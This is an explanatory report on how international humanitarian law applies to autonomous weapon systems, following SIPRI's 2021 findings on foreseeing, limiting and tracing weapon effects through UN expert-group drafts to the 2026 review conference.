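The rules on weapons require foresight, because nobody can tell whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if they can't predict its behaviour. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires it more directly, by obliging a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances.

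Users may be unable to foresee a weapon's effects because of its design, because it was poorly tested, or because they send a well-tested weapon somewhere too unpredictable. In each case, using the weapon is likely to be unlawful.

Legal reviews are a rather weak safeguard against this. In 2021 few states were known to conduct them regularly, no international body oversaw them, and states had no agreed standards. States that import weapons may lack the expertise to examine the software, and some rely on the manufacturer's documents. Governments also disagree about what to review. Some, including the United States, think the targeting rules do not necessarily decide whether a weapon is lawful, because most weapons have some lawful use and the user is responsible for finding it. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that reviewers of AWS can separate a weapon's lawfulness from the targeting rules so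 sharply. They are right, since whoever writes the target profile does part of the commander's targeting in advance.

Software updates create another difficulty, because a reviewer approves only the version of the weapon they reviewed. Some states and experts would require a new review when an update changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects how the law applies. Often only testing can show whether an update does this, so in practice somebody would have to test nearly every update, even if lawyers looked at only a few.

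Machine learning makes the problem worse if the weapon keeps learning in use. Austria, Germany and Switzerland say a weapon must not learn to override the mission parameters its commander has set. The ICRC goes further and thinks a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature if its functioning could change after an attack had begun, so that it applied force in ways the user did not foresee. Retraining between missions is less troubling, because engineers can test the new version before anyone launches it. States had barely discussed such retraining by 2021, although it seems more likely than learning in use.

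### Administering the operation

A commander must be able to limit a weapon's effects as well as foresee them. If a commander knows that a weapon will follow a tank into a crowded market and fire, the targeting rules require the commander to prevent that. The commander therefore needs some means of limiting what the weapon does, such as the controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision that Boulanin, Davison and colleagues described in 2020. If no available combination of controls would keep the effects within the law, using the weapon is unlawful.

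Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level". According to Boulanin and colleagues, Germany uses advisers trained in law, Cameroon and France use advisers with military rank, and the United Kingdom mixes civilian and military experts. An adviser on an AWS also has to understand its sensors and software, and may have no time to call an engineer. Few dispute that an adviser should be available while the mission is being programmed, but there is disagreement about whether one must remain available after launch.

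Boulanin and colleagues also warn that reviewers and advisers may each rely on the other to judge how a weapon will behave where it is used. A reviewer could approve a weapon assuming that someone will check the surroundings, while an adviser assumes that the reviewer has already checked how the weapon behaves in them. Boulanin and colleagues suggest guidelines that divide the work. A simpler remedy would be for every review to end with a list of conditions, as some already do, which the adviser must then check.

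### Tracing the effects to people

The requirement that people be able to trace a weapon's effects comes from the law on responsibility, and it differs in kind from the other two conditions. Boulanin and colleagues say that using a weapon whose effects people cannot foresee would probably be unlawful, and that using one whose effects they cannot limit would be unlawful. They say that a weapon whose effects people cannot trace would prevent anyone from assessing or imposing responsibility. Such a weapon might still strike only lawful targets, so the case for calling its use unlawful has to rest on states' general duty to ensure respect for IHL, which includes suppressing and punishing violations.

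A state is responsible for a violation if the conduct is attributable to it, breaches one of its obligations, and has no recognised excuse. The state must then make reparation. The breach need not be a war crime and can be an omission. The United States, for instance, accepts that a state is responsible if a violation resulted from inadequate training or supervision.

Responsibility is harder to settle when the harm is an accident. If the state's agents could reasonably have foreseen the harm, the state is presumably responsible, whether they overlooked the risk or ignored it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, some states and lawyers call it a "true accident", for which the state is not necessarily responsible. The worry is that states will call every error by a complicated machine a true accident, or plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond the state's control. But a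 state cannot plead *force majeure* if it "has assumed the risk" of the event, and a government that fields a weapon knowing it to be unpredictable has arguably assumed that risk. Some experts would go further and make states strictly liable, so that they would have to pay even without fault.

Criminal responsibility also requires a guilty mind. The culprit is more likely to be a commander who did not check what else was on the road than a user who programmed a weapon to kill civilians. The IHL treaties give no clear basis for treating a failure to take precautions as a war crime, though under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, it can form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Additional Protocol I requires the offender to have acted "wilfully", and states disagreed long before AWS about whether this covers recklessness, which means knowingly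 running a serious risk. If it doesn't, commanders can use an unpredictable weapon with little risk of prosecution. Including recklessness would deter them and make it easier to prosecute a reckless designer, though prosecutors would still have to connect the designer, who may have worked years earlier and in peacetime, to a crime committed in war.

All of this requires evidence, so Boulanin and colleagues suggest electronic records of who decided what, and on-board recorders that store what the sensors detected and what the weapon did. Without these records, a commander could claim that misconduct was a malfunction, and investigators might not be able to tell a careless launch from an enemy's deliberate interference with the sensors. In 2022, SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* observed that participants in the policy debate had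 still paid little attention to how people would be held responsible in practice.

### An illustration: a weapon that is wrong 5 per cent of the time

Boulanin and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon system that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time can pass a legal review. Practitioners told them that it depends on the case.

The question is ambiguous to begin with. A weapon can miss a real target, which is mainly a military problem, or mistake a civilian object for a target, which is a legal one. Assume that this weapon does each 5 per cent of the time and fires at whatever it flags. Over 20 hours, 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles use a road. The weapon flags

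10 × 0.95 = 9.5 military vehicles and 200 × 0.05 = 10 civilian ones.

So more than half of the weapon's strikes hit civilians, although it is "95 per cent accurate". The table shows what happens when the user changes the circumstances but not the weapon. The figures are based on the assumptions of steady civilian traffic of 10 vehicles an hour and military vehicles travelling in one convoy.

| How the user employs the weapon | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck |
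|---|---|---|
| On the road for 20 hours | 9.5 | 10 |
| On the road for 20 hours, with a supervisor who vetoes nine in ten wrong strikes and no right ones | 9.5 | 1 |
| On the road only for the hour in which the convoy passes | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| In an area with no civilian vehicles | 9.5 | 0 |

The 20-hour mission without a supervisor would be unlawful under either reading of the law. If there are no civilian vehicles, the error rate doesn't create a problem in distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but the user must still consider people nearby and soldiers who may surrender.

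The one-hour mission is harder to judge, because it still has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of striking at least one civilian vehicle. The ICRC considers activating an AWS where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes an indiscriminate attack, and this mission probably meets that description. A government on the effects-based side might ask whether relying on the weapon was reasonable, given the alternatives. A supervisor would help only if they had a better view than the weapon's sensors, since someone who sees the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistake.

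The figures also affect criminal responsibility. On the unsupervised 20-hour mission, the weapon is practically certain to hit a civilian vehicle, and a commander who knows this can hardly claim the hit was an accident. On the one-hour mission, the commander knows only of a risk, so a prosecution may depend on whether recklessness counts as wilful.

Real errors would not occur at one steady rate. If the software confuses one model of van with an army truck, it may flag every van of that model, and an error rate measured on a test range may not hold on a road in winter. A reviewer could reasonably approve this weapon for places without civilian traffic and refuse it for roads. Those who want reviewers to compare the weapon with human performance might be more lenient, while others argue that machines should meet a higher standard than people.

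### A ship's gun and a swarm

Boulanin and colleagues mention two weapons near opposite ends of the range. One is a close-in weapon system, typically a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Some states have already explained how its use can comply with the law in all four dimensions. The crew knows who switched it on, its targets are military by nature, it fires within seconds of detecting them, and it protects a small area around the ship. The ICRC reports that militaries use most existing autonomous weapons in similar conditions, away from civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. But the gun's use might no longer comply if the captain left it in automatic mode on entering a busy port.

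The other is a swarm of anti-personnel weapons in a populated area. Boulanin and colleagues ask what combination of people, timing and place would make its use lawful or unlawful, and leave the answer to states. All three conditions look hard to meet. The ICRC notes that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody programmed, so a commander can predict only the probabilities of their effects. A person's legal status can change in seconds, faster than a supervisor could follow across dozens of weapons. After a wrongful death, investigators would have to work out which weapon fired, what information it had received from the others, and whose instruction or design choice was to blame. A commander could reduce the danger by clearing civilians from the area first, but this would no longer be a case of use in a populated area, and it would still be hard to recognise wounded and surrendering soldiers.

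## How the report entered the UN talks, and where its questions stand

SIPRI's 2021 report recommends that states deepen their discussion of what the law requires, share the practical measures they use to comply with it, and state the ethical basis for keeping people involved. An appendix lists questions to guide the legal discussion, and the authors suggest working through them in scenario exercises.

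In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a November 2021 post for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bruun explained how such exercises would work. Delegates would take a specific weapon and setting, then vary who decides, when and where, to see which tasks a machine may perform and which must stay with people. They might start with a drone that searches for radars over open country, then move it closer to a town or let it fly for a day instead of an hour.

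Governments that disagree in principle may find that they would forbid the same mission. But a government that gives a definite answer about a realistic weapon may reveal what it owns or plans to buy, and other states may later hold it to that answer.

Sharing practical measures is easier in one respect, because governments can compare how they train operators or limit a weapon's range without agreeing on why they do so. The recommendation on ethics also matters legally, because a government may want a person behind every strike on the grounds that killing by machine is undignified. If the targeting rules turn out to allow strikes without one, no reading of those rules is likely to satisfy that government, and it would need a new rule.

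### The route to Geneva

On 29 June 2021, very soon after publishing the report, SIPRI held an online briefing where GGE delegates, the report's intended readers, could hear the findings and exchange views informally. Felix Baumann, Switzerland's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, opened the briefing. Switzerland was one of the report's three funders. The speakers were Boulanin, Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School and Maya Brehm, a legal adviser at the ICRC.

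Bruun's post appeared a few weeks before the treaty's Sixth Review Conference, where states had to decide what the group would do next. Bruun argued that IHL is clear about which effects are unlawful but less clear about how armed forces may produce lawful ones, so states risk reaching "radically different conclusions" about the same situation. The conference, held from 13 to 17 December 2021 (United Nations, 2022), kept the group going but did not open negotiations on a new treaty.

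The evidence that the report influenced the talks is thin. A briefing and a blog post show that delegates had the chance to learn about it, but not that anyone changed a position or a draft because of it. Later UN drafts resemble the report in places. For example, they would have users limit the types of target, the duration and the geographical scope of a weapon's operation. But the ICRC had proposed limits on the same things to the GGE on 11 June 2021, and SIPRI and the ICRC had discussed them in their joint 2020 study. The drafts also require users to be able to limit a weapon's effects, which Additional Protocol I has required since 1977.

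In June 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a collection of realistic situations, across several domains, in which forces might use autonomous weapons for targeting. It provides much of the material that delegates would need for the exercises SIPRI proposed. But this does not show that SIPRI's report led to the compendium, because SIPRI and the ICRC had already used scenarios at their 2019 workshop, and other people could easily have had the idea independently.

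A better sign of interest is that the British foreign ministry paid for a sequel.

### The follow-up of 2023

In November 2022 SIPRI brought 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities to Stockholm for two days. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) used the experts' views and papers that states had sent to the GGE to examine what IHL permits, prohibits and requires. Their study is narrower than the 2021 report because it concentrates on the rules for attacks and largely leaves aside legal reviews, legal advice and the punishment of violations.

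The biggest change from 2021 concerns the effects-based reading, which holds that any mix of people and machines will do if the effects are lawful. All the participants seemed to accept, to varying degrees, that nobody may fully automate compliance with IHL, because decisions to use force must involve human agency. The United States and the United Kingdom still saw no legal obstacle to relying heavily on machines, provided that decisions reflect human agency and people remain accountable, which is a more modest position than the effects-based reading.

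However, the agreement is weaker than it looks. Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of "human agency" is contested. The experts disagreed on whether a commander who decides on Monday what a weapon may strike on Friday has exercised enough of it. Some wanted the judgement to come reasonably close in time to the attack, while others thought it could come much earlier if the technology and the circumstances allowed. The workshop was also small and held in English, some smaller governments could not send a legal adviser, and the British funders had their own position in the debate.

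The participants came closest to a concrete answer on the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Most or all of them agreed that engineers might be able to program a form of doubt into a weapon, but only as an extra safeguard. They also agreed that a human would still have to judge whether there was doubt.

They disagreed about whether today's limits on relying on machines are legal or merely technical. Bruun and colleagues asked states to specify which kind they mean.

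Another dispute concerned the rule that an attack must be directed at a "specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken this to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, whereas an AWS searches for anything that fits its target profile. Some experts thought a class of targets could be specific enough, but others thought the objective had to be a single target. The stricter view could rule out sending a weapon to find and attack several separate targets on one mission, and that ability is a large part of the appeal of AWS to armed forces. The United States holds that a commander may use a weapon to strike specific targets that the commander didn't know of when activating it.

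The 2021 report had concluded that users must be able to foresee a weapon's effects. The workshop produced a list of what they need to know to do so:

- the kinds of people and objects the weapon might strike in its area and period of operation
- what will influence whether and when it uses force
- what in the surroundings could affect how it works
- how and when the user can interact with it
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
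- the risk of errors, malfunctions and misidentified targets

Several participants thought it unrealistic to expect users to know in depth how engineers had programmed the weapon. The experts agreed that users don't need absolute certainty about a weapon's effects, but disagreed on how much uncertainty the law allows. Some proposed that users be "reasonably certain", and others preferred the general standard that commanders assess the available information in good faith. Everyone seemed to agree that a weapon that is "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves, is unlawful. At least a handful thought that weapons that keep learning during use are indiscriminate by nature, while a few replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if engineers had tested its ability to learn beforehand.

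They also disagreed about whether the duty of precaution affects design. Some held that developers must build weapons that let users cancel an attack. Others saw a fail-safe as just a feature that a commander considers when choosing a weapon, and thought that using a weapon nobody can recall could still be lawful in limited circumstances.

Almost every disagreement depended on context, so Bruun and colleagues mainly recommended scenario exercises. They wanted states to use these exercises to identify unlawful designs and uses, specify what the law requires of each person involved, and separate legal limits from ethical, political and military ones.

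### The chair's draft

In November 2023 the treaty's members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks.

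The version of 18 December 2025 shows how far the chair thought states could go. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of AWS comply with international law. The draft lists measures that states "should" take to ensure this. The table compares these measures and a related passage on legal reviews with the questions in SIPRI's 2021 report.

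| Question | Answer in the December 2025 draft | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person make the legal assessment? | Yes, particularly of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | How early, and with how much help from machines |
| Who is responsible? | People in "a responsible chain of command and control" | Whether one commander must make the whole assessment |
| What may the weapon attack? | "Military objects" | Whether this includes objects that are military only because of their use |
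| For how long? | Users limit the duration and the number of engagements | Any maximum, and how long an assessment stays valid |
| Where? | Within a limited area and "a defined perimeter" | How large the area may be, and whether civilians may be present |
| Must someone supervise? | Not necessarily, as a self-destruct or similar mechanism may be enough | When a supervisor is needed |
| May the weapon learn in use? | Not if this significantly changes its mission parameters without human intervention | What counts as significant |
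| When does an update need a new review? | When it significantly affects targeting functions or expected effects | How reviewers can tell without testing every update |

On supervision, the draft is closer to the American and French positions than to the position of states that infer a duty to supervise from the duty to cancel unlawful attacks. It would have states ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself, so a state could comply by fitting a timer, without anyone supervising the weapon.

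The limit on the number of engagements is a clever choice because it would work however states settle their disagreement over how many attacks a single launch contains. They can count how often a weapon fires at something without resolving that question.

The measure closest to the human-judgement reading would have a person assess the legal obligations. But that person could do this before launch, and the draft only states that governments "should" arrange it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved the formula on human judgement and control from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to AWS. A government that holds the effects-based reading could accept the formula there without conceding that the law already requires people to judge. The move made agreement easier but left the main question of the 2021 report unanswered.

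The draft prohibited using AWS whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. This matches two of SIPRI's three conditions for lawful use, that people can foresee a weapon's effects and administer its operation. The draft was weaker on the third, that people can trace what the weapon did. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the chair had deleted a call for effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". It also wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control.

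### What the group adopted

By July 2026 the chair had turned the text into a draft final report. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft's requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and its detailed measures on human judgement and control.

But the draft no longer contained the restriction on targets. The ICRC had understood "military objects" to mean objectives that are military by nature, and asked the group to restore the restriction in those terms. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The draft also had no ban on weapons aimed at people. The ICRC wanted one, partly because police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire such weapons. It still thought the draft was a good enough basis for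 negotiating a treaty.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In the last week, delegates changed the central phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" need not apply to "control", which might let a government argue that a machine can supply it. According to United Nations transcripts, Greece told the group that it preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Türkiye said that the phrase sets no new legal standard.

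The group also agreed on a description of the weapons, which states had failed to do in 2021. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator intervening. SIPRI had left lethality out of its definition. The group's wording requires only that a system be capable of killing, so it could still apply to a weapon sent to destroy a radar.

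In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari raises a different problem. Earlier drafts of the description required a system's components to be "functionally integrated", but the final wording requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination may change from one strike to the next. Read literally, the description could cover even a sensor that might contribute to an attack, and states might then have to give it a legal review as part of a weapon. The 2021 report dealt mainly with which people make up the "user" of a weapon, but on Sari's account it can also be unclear which machines make up the weapon.

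The following week a committee met to prepare the Seventh Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, though it still considered the common understanding a real achievement. Russia welcomed the report and called human control important for complying with IHL, but said that states should decide for themselves what form it takes. Russia's position is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's proposal that states work out together what type and degree of human involvement the law requires.

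### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The main dispute was whether to start negotiating a treaty.

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to do so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number passed 70 during the expert group's session in March 2026, when a group of African states joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

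Austria made the fullest case for a treaty at the preparatory meeting. It argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve what ten years of discussion had left open, and that states needed legal clarity to avoid many different national interpretations. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly appealed to states in August to use the conference to move to negotiations. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch conceded that the GGE's report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but found it sufficient to begin negotiations.

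Reuters reported in March 2026, in a story carried by ThePrint, that Russia and the United States were among those that opposed new binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons could have large humanitarian advantages. It wanted the GGE to continue as a forum for discussion. Türkiye also opposed a binding instrument.

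The United Kingdom and China were less definite, and neither committed itself to a treaty at that meeting. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that built on the report and preserved the consensus. China supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept.

The conference opened on 16 November 2026. Russia delayed the start in a procedural dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). States had planned to finish on 20 November but continued until the 21st. Ziegler describes the result as a minimal consensus.

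The members extended the GGE's work to 2028 and asked it to draft an instrument by consensus, but they did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. For supporters of a treaty, this is some progress from the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. Opponents gave up little, because they can help draft the rules for two years and still refuse to make them binding. The consensus requirement also lets them block detailed requirements on supervision or targets.

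Within two weeks, the ICRC again argued for one of the missing provisions, a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It did so in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its blog on 3 December.
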